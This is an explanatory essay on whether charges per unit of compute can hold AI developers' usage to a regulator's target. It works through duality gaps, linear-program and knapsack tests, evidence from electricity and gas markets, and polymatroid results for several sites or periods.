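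Economists reached results of this kind in the late 1960s. According to Harks and Schwarz, the idea of convexifying an economic model began with Shapley and Shubik and with Starr. In 1969 Starr studied a market in which people trade goods at common prices but may have non-convex preferences. He convexified the market, found prices at which supply matched demand in the convexified version, and looked for the closest outcome in the original market.

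The Shapley–Folkman theorem determines how close the two can be. Any total that participants can reach when all of them may mix their options can also be reached with at most one participant mixing for each resource, while everyone else uses a real option. For a single resource such as compute, at most one developer has to mix. In the argument above, this is the developer whose move carries the load past the target. Economists often treat large markets as if they were convex because, with thousands of traders, one participant's lump is too small to matter much. AI has only a few developers of the largest size, so one developer's lump could matter more.

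### Reasons to expect jumps

Fixed costs are the simplest source of jumps in usage. Suppose a developer's value is 10x − x²/2 as before, but it must also pay 18 for staff and buildings if it uses any compute. At a price of 4, it uses 6 units and has 18 left after paying the charge, which just covers the fixed cost. At any higher price it would lose money by staying open, so it closes. Its usage falls smoothly from 10 units to 6 as the price rises from 0 to 4, then jumps to 0.

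AI developers make large commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. But a fixed cost creates a jump only while the developer can still avoid it. Once Anthropic has signed a contract to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, that payment no longer affects how much it wants to use them. A charge announced before such commitments is therefore more likely to cause jumps than one announced afterwards.

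A second possible source of non-convexity is the minimum useful size of a training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. If only a next-generation model would attract customers, a run of half the necessary size might be worth very little. However, GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that developers have some choice over the size of a run and that a charge might lead them to train smaller models instead of giving up.

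Developers also add computing capacity in large blocks. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI counts as 470,000 H100-equivalents. That is around 40 percent of the median estimate of the compute used by Anthropic, the campus's main or only user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its reported spending on cloud compute in 2025.

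These deals show that developers add compute in big steps, but they decide separately how much of it to use. A company with a large campus can run half the chips, or rent some of them out as xAI did. If a charge applies to every chip-hour, including idle ones, the developer may have to decide whether to keep a whole campus, and its usage could change abruptly. A charge per operation would let it cut back gradually.

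Winner-take-most markets can make a developer's compute use jump as the price changes, even when compute is perfectly divisible. Suppose a developer and a rival share a market worth 100 in proportion to the squares of their compute, so a small lead brings a much larger share. If the rival uses 5 units, then x units are worth 100x²/(x² + 25) to the developer. At a price of 10 per unit, the developer can match the rival's 5 units and break even. At any higher price it drops out, so its usage jumps from 5 to zero. If the market were divided in simple proportion to compute, the developer's value curve would be concave and its usage would fall smoothly to zero as the price rose to 20. Whether usage jumps depends on how steeply the rewards rise for the developer in the lead. The example holds the rival's usage fixed, although the rival would face the same charge.

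### Reasons to expect smooth demand

Final training runs, which produce the models that developers release, account for a minority of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of their final runs. OpenAI's figures come from earlier estimates for 2024, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they went public in January 2026.

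| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. A developer facing a higher price could run fewer or smaller experiments, so this part of its demand should change fairly smoothly.

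The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu converted estimates of training operations into dollars by assuming how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent. For MiniMax, a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of the estimated training cost, and excluding that model's family lowers the final runs' share to 12.2 percent. The figures also measure spending, whereas a regulator might charge for operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

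Serving customers is more divisible still, because each request needs only a little compute and a developer can turn away the least profitable ones first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between R&D and *inference*, which means running finished models for users. In 2024, R&D took a larger share. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so less of its demand came from the divisible work of serving customers.

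If OpenAI's final runs took the same share of R&D compute in 2025 as in 2024, they used only about 5 percent of its total compute. But more than 5 percent of its demand may be lumpy, because developers run many of their experiments to prepare for a final run, and these lose much of their value if the run never happens. Serving customers also depends on having a model they want to use. A charge high enough to make OpenAI abandon its next large model could therefore eliminate a good part of its research demand too, even though it could cut each experiment separately. Some of that research would keep its value if the findings helped with smaller or later models.

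There is some support for smooth demand in models of how research progresses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

With labour held fixed, each doubling of R&D compute speeds up progress by about 37 percent, so each additional unit of compute contributes less than the one before, as convex costs require.

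But the labour in this formula includes AI systems, which run on compute. If a developer could double both its research labour and its R&D compute by buying more chips, its progress would also double, because the two exponents add up to 1. Progress would then be linear in compute, which leaves no duality gap but makes the load very sensitive to the price. Human researchers are harder to multiply, so returns to compute should still diminish somewhat. The formula also measures progress rather than money, so if a slight lead over rivals brings disproportionate profits, the value of compute could still show increasing returns.

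None of this evidence measures a developer's value curve directly. The spending shares show what companies chose when compute carried no special charge, and companies might reorganise their work completely at a much higher price. The data still suggest that demand would respond smoothly to a modest charge, since developers have many experiments and customers they could give up first. Large jumps in demand are more likely when a charge threatens an entire model, campus or company.

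### How large could the miss be?

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give rough numbers for the half-jump bound. For each of several parts of the industry, the table shows the largest possible miss if that part were the largest all-or-nothing decision. It compares that miss with the five largest developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents and with the roughly 16 million operating worldwide. For simplicity, it assumes that these chips would otherwise run all year.

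| Largest all-or-nothing decision | H100-equivalents | Largest miss, as a share of the five developers' compute | Largest miss, as a share of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's final training runs | 84,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| The Project Rainier campus in Indiana | 470,000 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| All of OpenAI's R&D | 870,000 | 7% | 2.7% |
| The whole of OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 14% | 5.4% |

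If only final training runs are indivisible, the resulting error hardly matters, because it would be much smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute developers use. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI alone runs from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million units. The error could be serious if a price could push a whole company out of the market. A regulator trying to halve the five developers' compute could then miss its target by 28 percent, because an error of the same number of units is twice as large relative to the halved total.

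These are worst cases for a regulator that knows the critical prices. The miss reaches half a jump only when the target is in the middle of it, and many targets will not be inside a jump. The figures also leave out the rental market. If OpenAI suddenly gave up a million chips, their owners would probably cut the rent to attract other customers, so the load would fall by less than OpenAI's own usage.

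A charge that covers more users makes each lump smaller relative to the total, as the last two columns of the table show. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that time, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But cloud companies rent to many customers, so even a large owner's total can change gradually.

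However, the largest users are growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster each year than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. If each then had about 40 percent and a charge drove one out of the market, the largest possible miss would be about 20 percent of the world's compute.

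## How can a linear program show whether a target is reachable?

If each developer chooses from a finite list of options, a standard calculation called a linear program can determine whether any price will reach a particular target. The half-jump bound can't determine this, since it only limits how far a regulator can miss the target.

A linear program is a problem of finding the highest or lowest value of a sum such as 60a + 40b, where the unknowns a and b must satisfy limits on similar sums, such as 10a + 10b ≤ 15. Computers routinely solve linear programs with millions of unknowns, but the answers may be fractions. For example, the solution to a linear program for planning a bus service might be to buy 3.5 buses. A solution is *integral* if all its unknowns are whole numbers. Requiring whole numbers usually makes the problem much harder to solve.

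### Weights on plans

Suppose developer i has a menu of plans, where plan k uses x_ik units of compute and is worth v_ik. Using no compute is normally on the menu too. The linear program gives each plan a weight α_ik of zero or more, and picks the weights that make

the sum of v_ik α_ik over all developers and plans

as large as possible, subject to two limits:

- each developer's weights add up to 1; and
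- the load, which is the sum of x_ik α_ik over all developers and plans, is at most u.

A weight of 1 means that the developer carries out the whole plan, and a weight of 0.5 means that it carries out half. If the weights had to be whole numbers, the linear program would be the planner's master problem. Corollary 4.5 of Harks and Schwarz turns the program into a test of whether a target is reachable.

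**A target u is enforceable if and only if the program has an optimal solution that gives each developer one whole plan and uses all of u.**

For weak enforceability, the solution may leave part of u unused.

The test works because the linear program lets a developer split its weight between plans. This replaces the developer's value function with its concave envelope, which leaves no duality gap. The program's best value therefore equals μ(λ), the lowest bound obtainable from any price. If each developer must choose one whole plan, the best value may be lower, and the difference is the duality gap. Bikhchandani and Mamer proved the equivalent result for markets in indivisible items in 1997, and Harks and Schwarz derive it as a special case.

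### Developers A and B

Developer A can do a training run that uses 10 units of compute and is worth 60, and developer B can do one that uses the same amount and is worth 40. Either can also use none. If a and b are the weights on the two runs, the program maximises 60a + 40b while keeping 10a + 10b at or below u and each weight between 0 and 1. Compute is worth 6 per unit to A and 4 per unit to B, so the best solution allocates compute to A's run first.

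With a target of 15 units, the linear program's solution is all of A's run and half of B's, for a value of 80. Only one whole run fits within 15 units, and the better one is worth 60. The gap between the two values is 20, so no price brings total use to the target.

In this case the failure is obvious, because two runs of 10 units can never add up to 15. It is less obvious if a third developer, C, has a run that uses 5 units and is worth 10. A and C together would use exactly 15 units, and their runs would be worth 70. But the program's maximum is still 80, from A and half of B, so the target remains out of reach. C will pay at most 2 per unit, and B would also buy at any price that low.

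With a target of 10 and only A and B in the market, the best solution is A's whole run, which uses all 10 units. Any price from 4 to 6 enforces this target, since A will pay up to 6 and B will pay only up to 4. B is indifferent at exactly 4 and A at exactly 6, so a regulator would do better to charge 5, which leaves each with a single best choice.

With a target of 25, both runs go ahead and 5 units remain unused. That solution consists of whole plans but doesn't use all of u, so the target is only weakly enforceable, at a price of zero.

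A target can be reachable even if the linear program gives a fractional answer. If B's run were also worth 60, doing half of each run would be optimal for a target of 10, but so would doing either run in full. A computer might report only the split solution. The regulator should therefore compare the program's best value with the best value from whole plans that use exactly u. The target is enforceable if the two are equal.

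The Shapley–Folkman theorem implies that with a single resource, the program never has to split more than one developer. In the example, that developer is B. If B could do half its run for half the value, a price of 4 would enforce the target of 15.

### Plans that mix yes-or-no choices with amounts

Real plans often combine a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open a data centre, with a choice of how much compute to use. Harks and Schwarz extend the test to such *mixed-integer* plans if the limits on them are linear and bounded and the developer's costs are linear or concave. Concave costs mean that each further unit of compute is worth at least as much as the one before. At any price, a developer with such costs has a best choice at a corner of the set of plans open to it, such as no data centre or a full one. There are finitely many corners, and they can serve as the menu.

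The condition for enforceability then allows fractional weights if the developer can carry out the weighted average of the plans and that average is worth as much as the program assumes.

Suppose a developer can open a data centre at a fixed cost of 30 and then use up to 10 units of compute there, each worth 8. A full data centre is worth 50 after the fixed cost. For a target of 4 units, the linear program assigns the full data centre a weight of 0.4, for a value of 20. The developer cannot open 0.4 of a data centre, though, and using 4 units in a whole one is worth only 2 after the fixed cost. The target is not enforceable because 2 is less than 20.

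If the developer has already committed to paying for the data centre, using 4 units is worth 32, exactly 0.4 times the 80 it gets from using all 10. A price of 8 per unit then enforces the target, but the developer is indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 10.

The test does not cover a smooth value curve such as 10x − x²/2, because the developer's best amount of compute changes gradually with the price and no finite menu contains every amount it might choose. If some developers have smooth curves and others choose from a finite set of plans, a regulator could approximate the smooth curves with a menu of closely spaced amounts.

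### Reading the price from the dual

Every linear program has a partner called its *dual*. If the original looks for a maximum, the dual looks for a minimum, and the two have the same best value. Here the dual has one unknown for the price, λ, and one for each developer, s_i. It makes

λu + s_1 + … + s_n

as small as possible, subject to

s_i ≥ v_ik − λx_ik for every developer i and every plan k, and λ ≥ 0.

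The right-hand side of the first condition is what developer i would have left after carrying out plan k and paying for the compute. The smallest possible s_i is therefore the developer's best payoff at price λ, and the sum is the bound μ(λ). Solving the dual means finding the price with the lowest bound. The table shows the calculation for A and B.

| Price λ | A's best payoff | B's best payoff | Bound for u = 10 | Bound for u = 15 |
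|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 85 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 105 |

For a target of 10, the bound is lowest at prices from 4 to 6, which are the prices that enforce the target. For a target of 15, the bound is lowest at a price of 4, but no price enforces that target. At 4, A does its run and B is indifferent, so the load is either 10 or 20. The dual produces a price even when no price can enforce the target, so a regulator should check that a solution in whole plans exists before relying on that price.

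Electricity markets use such prices even when the prices don't balance supply and demand exactly. *Copositive Characterizations of Convex Hull Pricing* (2026) describes a version that replaces each power station's set of options with all the mixtures of them, then takes the price from the dual. Methods that find the exact price require heavy computation when a market is large and covers many periods, according to *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026).

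### What the regulator has to ask

A developer that can do or skip each of 30 separate projects has more than a billion possible plans on its menu. The original program would need a weight for each plan. The dual has only n + 1 unknowns, but it still has a condition for every plan.

The regulator can avoid listing the plans by asking each developer, "What would you use at this price?" Computer scientists call a reliable source of such answers a *demand oracle*. Suppose the regulator is testing λ = 5 and s_A = 8. A says that at a price of 5 it would do its run, which would leave it with 10. Since 10 is more than 8, the trial values break one of A's conditions. If A's best plan had left it with 8 or less, all of A's plans would have met their conditions, so one answer is enough to check them all.

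The ellipsoid method uses these answers to solve the dual. It starts with a region that must contain the solution and tests the point at its centre. If that point breaks a condition, the method discards a part of the region where every point breaks the same condition. Otherwise, it discards the part where the sum would be higher. It then draws a smaller region around the rest and repeats the test. If the price were the only unknown, the method would repeatedly narrow a range of prices.

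Harks and Schwarz prove (Theorem 4.7) that the program's best value can be computed in *polynomial time* if developers' answers can be. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. The developer with 30 projects can answer easily if the projects don't affect one another. It compares each project's value with the cost of its compute, which takes 30 comparisons instead of a billion.

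The regulator therefore doesn't need complete value curves, but it does need to know how much compute each chosen plan uses and what the plan is worth. The theorem also assumes the answers are correct, and a developer that expects its answers to affect the price may have a reason to give false ones.

### Finding the best whole plans

For the test, the regulator has to solve the linear program and also work out what whole plans can achieve. If each developer has one all-or-nothing plan, working that out is the *knapsack problem*, in which a hiker chooses items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. Here the items are developers' plans, and the weight limit is the target.

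The knapsack problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

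Even deciding whether a target is enforceable can be hard. Suppose four developers have all-or-nothing plans of 7, 11, 13 and 19 units, and every unit is worth 5 to them. Above a price of 5, nobody uses any compute, and below it everyone goes ahead. At exactly 5, all four are indifferent, so a target is enforceable if some of the plans add up to it. Targets of 24 (11 + 13) and 26 (7 + 19) are enforceable, but 25 is not. There are only 16 combinations to check with four developers, but more than 10¹⁸ with 60, and no known method avoids a long search in every case.

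In practice, a regulator of AI compute could probably do the calculation. The knapsack problem is hard only if the amounts are very large or very precise. For moderate whole numbers, a computer can go through developers one at a time and record the highest value they could create at each possible load. If the target were 6 million H100-equivalents, counted in blocks of 1,000, and there were 100 developers, the record would have about 600,000 entries, which an ordinary computer could fill in quickly. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 chips would matter less than the uncertainty about how many chips developers use.

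### Why no guarantee is possible

*Why Prices Need Algorithms*, by Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, shows that in markets for indivisible items, the gap in difficulty between the two halves of the test affects whether suitable prices exist. If participants can easily work out what they would buy at given prices, but finding the best allocation is NP-hard, then some markets have no suitable prices unless P = NP.

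They first suppose that suitable prices exist in every market of some kind. The linear program then always has an optimal solution in whole plans, so its optimal value equals that of the best real allocation. The ellipsoid method can compute this value in polynomial time from the participants' answers. Since computing it is assumed to be NP-hard, P would then equal NP. Harks and Schwarz point out that the same argument applies to any resource allocation game in which their linear program works, so it also covers targets for compute.

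For all-or-nothing plans that use one resource, a regulator learns nothing new from the argument, since A and B already show that some targets are out of reach. The argument is more useful when counterexamples are harder to find. In one of Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen's cases, buyers value a set of items at the sum of the items' values, up to a cap. For compute, the items could be data centres of different sizes, each with its own price, and the cap could be the most capacity a developer can use. If the numbers are moderate, a developer can quickly work out which data centres to rent at given prices, but dividing the data centres among all the developers is still NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, some market of this kind must have no suitable prices.

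The argument doesn't show which market fails or how common such markets are. It also depends on an unproved but fairly mild assumption. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain NP-hard problems. The refutation doesn't affect the argument because it leaves open whether P equals NP.

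More elaborate prices don't necessarily help. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen consider buyers who want at most two items and a seller who prices pairs as well as single items, with the same prices for everyone. They show that these prices cannot always balance the market, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Prices that balance the market always exist if the seller can charge each buyer exactly what each bundle is worth to that buyer, but finding the allocation that earns the most revenue at those prices is the same as solving the original allocation problem.

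### Evidence from energy markets

Energy markets give some idea of how often suitable prices exist in practice. In *Nonconvex Equilibrium Models for Energy Markets*, Grübel, Huber and colleagues used Harks's duality theorem to build an algorithm that either finds such prices or proves that none exist. It first finds an optimal allocation and works out a candidate price from participants whose demand or supply is smooth. It then checks whether everyone else would choose their part of the allocation at that price. Checking one optimal allocation is enough, because any price that supports one supports them all.

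Tests of the algorithm covered 17 standard power-grid cases in which an operator could switch some lines on or off, each with six combinations of transport and switching costs. Suitable prices existed in 60 of these 102 runs, but in all 60, switching was so expensive that every switchable line stayed off. For gas networks, where the non-convexity comes from the physics of gas flow instead of yes-or-no choices, the algorithm finished within an hour on 84 of 96 test cases and found suitable prices for all 84.

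Hübner (2025), in *Approximate Equilibria in Nonconvex Markets*, examined real bids from nine European electricity auctions over 281 days in 2023. Each auction sets a price for every hour of the next day. A bid for a single hour can be accepted in part, while a package bid covers several hours and usually has to be accepted in full or rejected. The table shows the median daily volume of each type of bid, added up over the 24 hours, for five of the nine markets.

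| Market | Single-hour bids (GW) | Package bids (GW) | Days with suitable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 225 | 0.4 | 279 |
| Austria | 217 | 15 | 239 |
| Switzerland | 367 | 12 | 231 |
| Germany | 1,599 | 385 | 37 |
| United Kingdom | 387 | 222 | 15 |

Suitable prices were much more common where package bids made up a small share of the total. Hübner's explanation is that an indivisible bid can prevent a suitable price only if the bidder is indifferent between trading and not trading at the critical price, as B is at a price of 4. Even then, the bid causes no problem if another indifferent bidder has a divisible bid that can make up the difference.

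Hübner proves that in a simple model with n suppliers of equal size and random costs, of whom k can supply any amount up to their limit, the chance that a suitable price exists is exactly k/n. If the same held for compute and 8 out of 10 developers could scale their usage freely, the chance would be 80 percent. This is only a rough guide, because AI developers differ greatly in size and how much they value compute isn't random. But it suggests that a regulator should pay most attention to developers that would be close to giving up a large plan at the price it is considering.

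Even when no price passes the test, one may come close. In the United Kingdom, where suitable prices were rarest, about 69 percent of package bids allowed the auction to accept as little as 1 percent of the package. Such bids are almost divisible, but they still count as non-convex. Across the nine markets, Hübner finds that non-convexity caused notable difficulties on fewer than 5 percent of days.

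## What changes when compute is several resources rather than one?

A regulator may want to count compute as several resources, one for each site, chip type or period. A chip-hour in Virginia on a hot afternoon strains a different power grid from one in Norway at night, and software written for one type of chip may not run on another. The target u then becomes a list with one load for each resource. Each resource can have its own price, which is still the same for every developer.

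### One total or a list of targets

Suppose that at a price of λ per unit, developers together want 10 − λ units of compute at a site called North and 6 − λ at a site called South. A regulator that wants a total of 8 units can charge 4 at both sites, and developers will use 6 units in North and 2 in South. A grid operator that wants 4 units at each site has to charge 6 in North and 2 in South. The total is 8 in both cases, but the compute is worth 52 to developers in the first and only 48 in the second, because the separate targets move 2 units from North to South, where they are worth less.

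If only the total matters, the earlier results on duality gaps and jumps still apply when compute is split among several sites. For any total, each developer has a best way to divide it among the sites, and the value of that division depends only on the total. That value can therefore replace v_i(x_i) in the one-resource model.

This changes slightly if developers share a limit at one of the sites. Suppose North's grid connection supports only 5 units. To reach a total of 8, the regulator would charge 3 at both sites. At that price, developers want 3 units in South but 7 in North. An extra charge of 2 in North brings demand there down to 5. The regulator doesn't need to collect this extra charge, because the owners of North's data centres can raise their rents by the same amount.

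With several types of chip, the total is a weighted sum, and each chip's price has to be proportional to its weight. If the regulator counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100s, as Epoch AI does, an hour on a TPUv7 should cost 2.3 times as much as an hour on an H100. A developer that gets more than 2.3 times as much useful work out of the TPUv7 will then tend to shift towards it. Developers can therefore get more done while the total still meets the target.

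When each resource has its own target, each generally needs its own price. The duality theorem still holds, with developer i paying the sum of λ_j x_ij over all resources j. If compute is divisible and developers' costs are convex, every list of targets is weakly enforceable. Hitting every target exactly is harder than with one resource. For example, suppose the targets are 2 units in North and 4 in South, but a developer always uses the two sites in equal amounts. It uses 2 units at each site, and the price in South is zero.

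### Limits on groups of resources

Compute often comes in blocks, such as a rack of servers for a day. With one resource, there is no duality gap as long as each block is worth no more to the developer than the one before. With several resources, that condition is not enough, and whether suitable prices exist depends on how the blocks fit together. Harks identifies one kind of structure, the polymatroid, for which suitable prices always exist.

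Suppose a developer has room for 3 blocks at site A and 4 at site B, but the sites share a power line that supports only 5 in total. Adding site B raises the developer's limit from 0 to 4 if it has no other site, but only from 3 to 5 if it already has site A. A *polymatroid* is the set of choices allowed by limits on groups of resources, when those limits have diminishing returns in this sense.

More exactly, a function f gives each group S of resources a limit f(S), the largest number of blocks the developer can place in that group. The limits are whole numbers and meet three conditions:

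- the limit for the empty group is zero;
- the limit never falls when a group gains a resource; and
- for any two groups S and T, f(S) + f(T) is at least f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T), where S ∪ T contains every resource in either group and S ∩ T contains those in both.

The third condition, *submodularity*, is another way to state diminishing returns. The polymatroid is the set of all block placements that respect every limit.

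Many practical limits fit this definition. A developer might have a limit for each building, each region and the whole company. Nested limits like these always form a polymatroid.

Overlapping limits may not form a polymatroid. In a polymatroid, a developer that keeps adding blocks until it runs out of room always ends up with the same total. But suppose site B shares one power line with site A and another with site C, and each line supports one block. A developer that places a block at B fills both lines and has to stop at one block, while a developer that starts at A can also place a block at C, for a total of two.

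The theorem also doesn't cover all-or-nothing plans, which can cause jumps in demand. If a training run needs 10 blocks of compute and is worthless with 5, no set of upper limits can describe the choice, because limits that allow 10 blocks also allow 5. The theorem does cover compute that comes in whole blocks when plans aren't all-or-nothing.

### The theorem

Theorem 4.2 of Harks concerns developers that each have a fixed number of blocks to place. In terms of compute, it is as follows.

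**Suppose that each developer places a fixed total of whole blocks within polymatroid limits, and that each block has a cost that depends on the developer and the resource. Then every minimal target is enforceable.**

The total of these developers' loads is fixed, so one load can fall only if another rises. Every list of loads they could produce is therefore minimal, and the theorem covers all of them. Harks and Schwarz state the theorem in that form for developers that use at most one block of each resource.

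A table with a row for each developer and a column for each resource shows why it holds. Each cell contains the number of blocks the developer places on that resource. Each row must satisfy that developer's own limits, and because rows have no cells in common, these limits together form one large polymatroid over the cells. Each column's total can be at most the target for that resource, and these column limits form a second polymatroid over the same cells.

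The planner wants the cheapest table that satisfies both sets of limits. If it could use fractions of blocks, this would be a linear program, and some corner of the set of permitted tables would be optimal. Jack Edmonds proved that when two polymatroids with whole-number limits overlap, every corner of the overlap has whole-number coordinates. Fractions therefore don't help the planner, so the duality gap is zero and enforcing prices exist. This argument can fail with three sets of limits, because the overlap of three polymatroids can have fractional corners.

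Fast algorithms exist for finding the planner's best table, in contrast to the knapsack problem that arises with all-or-nothing plans.

### Two developers and three periods

Suppose two developers each have 2 blocks of work to do over three periods, with room for at most one block per period. The limit f(S) is 1 for a single period and 2 for any larger group of periods. The first developer's costs per block are 0, 1 and 3 in the three periods, perhaps because electricity prices rise or delay causes losses. The second developer's are 0, 1 and 2.

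Without a charge, both developers choose the first two periods, for a load of (2, 2, 0). To get (2, 1, 1) instead, the grid operator can charge 1.5 per block in the second period and nothing in the others. A block in the second period then costs each developer 2.5 in total. The first developer still uses that period, because the third would cost it 3, but the second developer moves to the third period, which costs it only 2. Any charge between 1 and 2 moves only the second developer, because moving costs it less.

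The developers can produce six different loads, and the table shows prices that enforce each of them.

| Target | Prices | First developer uses | Second developer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0, 1.5, 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 2.5, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 0, 3, 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 4, 0, 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
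| (1, 1, 2) | 4, 3, 0 | 3, and either 1 or 2 | 3, and either 1 or 2 |

In the first five rows, each developer has a single best choice. The last target is enforceable, but each developer has another choice that is equally good. The first period costs each developer exactly 1 less than the second, so any prices that lead one developer to use the first period and the other to use the second leave both indifferent between the two.

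Costs may also depend on how busy a period is, for example if electricity becomes more expensive as more developers run at the same time. The regulator can still calculate its prices as if each period's electricity cost were fixed at the level that goes with the target. A developer that moved to another period would add its own block to the load there, which could only make that period more expensive. Moving is therefore no more attractive than the regulator assumed, and the prices still work. Harks and Schwarz prove this for developers that use at most one block of each resource. The result holds even if these developers consider their own effect on congestion, as long as they take the regulator's prices as given.

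### From when to how much

In this example, prices affect when developers use compute but not how much they use. Each developer has to place 2 blocks, so the total is always 4. Raising all three prices by 100 would cost each developer another 200 but wouldn't move any blocks.

One way to let the total vary is to add a resource called "idle" for any blocks a developer decides not to run. Harks doesn't do this, so the argument below extends the theorem. We first need to check that a developer's choices still have the right structure.

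Let f(E) be the most blocks the developer can run over all the real resources. Groups without the idle resource keep their old limits, and any group that includes it has a limit of f(E). Returns still diminish, because adding a real resource to a group that already includes the idle resource doesn't raise the limit, and adding the idle resource to a group S raises it by f(E) − f(S), which shrinks as S grows. The new limits therefore define a polymatroid. Placing exactly f(E) blocks within them is the same as running any permitted number and leaving the rest idle.

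The theorem shows that every achievable combination of loads and idle blocks can be enforced with prices, but these may include a price on idle blocks. A developer with a fixed number of blocks responds only to differences between prices, so charging 2 for each idle block has the same effect as paying the developer 2 for each block it runs. A regulator that wants to use only charges has to set the price of idle blocks at zero.

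Under the weak version of the theorem, the price of idle blocks must be zero if their target is higher than developers could ever reach. Every list of targets for the real resources is therefore weakly enforceable without charging for idleness. Developers will use exactly the target amounts if the planner's best allocation does, which will often be the case when compute is scarce and every block is worth running.

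Suppose a block of work is worth 5 to the first developer and 4 to the second, before the costs in the example. After those costs, its net value in the first, second and third periods is 5, 4 and 2 to the first developer, and 4, 3 and 2 to the second. Each can still run up to 2 blocks. The regulator wants to cut the total from 4 blocks to 3. If it doesn't care when they run, it can charge 3.5 per block in every period. The first developer then runs 2 blocks and the second runs 1, for a load of (2, 1, 0) and a total net value of 13. If the regulator wants one block in each period, it can charge 4.5, 3.5 and 1.8. The first developer then uses the first two periods and the second uses the third, for a total net value of 11.

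When only the total matters, a uniform price can hold total use to any number of blocks up to what developers would use without a price. If a developer has polymatroid limits and a fixed value for each block in each period, each additional block adds no more value than the one before. In the example, the first developer's blocks are worth 5 and 4 to it, and the second developer's are worth 4 and 3.

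When each resource has its own target, the result is weaker. In an appendix, Harks states that if no block has a negative value, every achievable list is enforceable, even when developers can run less than their maximum. Harks and Schwarz repeat the claim for developers that use at most one block of each resource. A small example shows that this claim is too strong.

Suppose one developer can use only North, where a block is worth 1 to it. A second developer can run one block at either site, worth 10 in North and 1 in South. The target is one block at each site, which is achievable if the second developer uses South. But the first developer will use North only if the price there is at most 1. At that price, the second developer would gain at least 9 in North and at most 1 in South, so it would choose North too. To reach the target, the regulator would have to pay the second developer at least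 8 to use South. The planner's best allocation keeps the second developer in North and leaves South empty, so it doesn't use the whole target.

### Resources that developers need together

The examples so far have all depended on developers being able to replace one resource with another. Suppose instead that one developer needs two periods together. Running in both is worth 3 to it, and running in only one is worth nothing. A second developer has a single block of work, worth 2 in either period. The target is one block in each period.

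The planner's best option is to give both periods to the first developer, for a value of 3. That developer will pay at most 3 for the pair, but the second developer stays out only if each period costs at least 2, which would make the pair cost at least 4. The alternative is to give one period to the second developer and leave the other unused. The unused period must have a price of zero, and the second developer would then pay nothing for its own period, since it could switch to the free one. But if both periods are free, the first developer wants them too, so no prices work for either allocation.

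If the regulator charges the same price in both periods and raises it gradually, demand falls from 3 blocks to 1 as the price passes 1.5, then to zero as it passes 2. These drops are like the jumps in the one-resource case, and treating the two periods as one resource with a target of 2 wouldn't help.

Economists have long known of this problem. *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* (Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, 2024) gives a similar example with fruit, which it traces to papers from 1970 and 1982. One shopper wants an apple and a banana together, and another would be happy with either one.

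*Tropical Analysis* (2023) traces the difficulty to the combined value of the resources, which may not be concave even when each participant's own value is. In the two-period example, suppose the second period always has one block. The two developers can create a value of 2 if the first period has no blocks, and 5 if it has two. If the combined value were concave, one block in each period would create at least 3.5, the average of 2 and 5, but the developers can create only 3. The difference of 0.5 is the duality gap.

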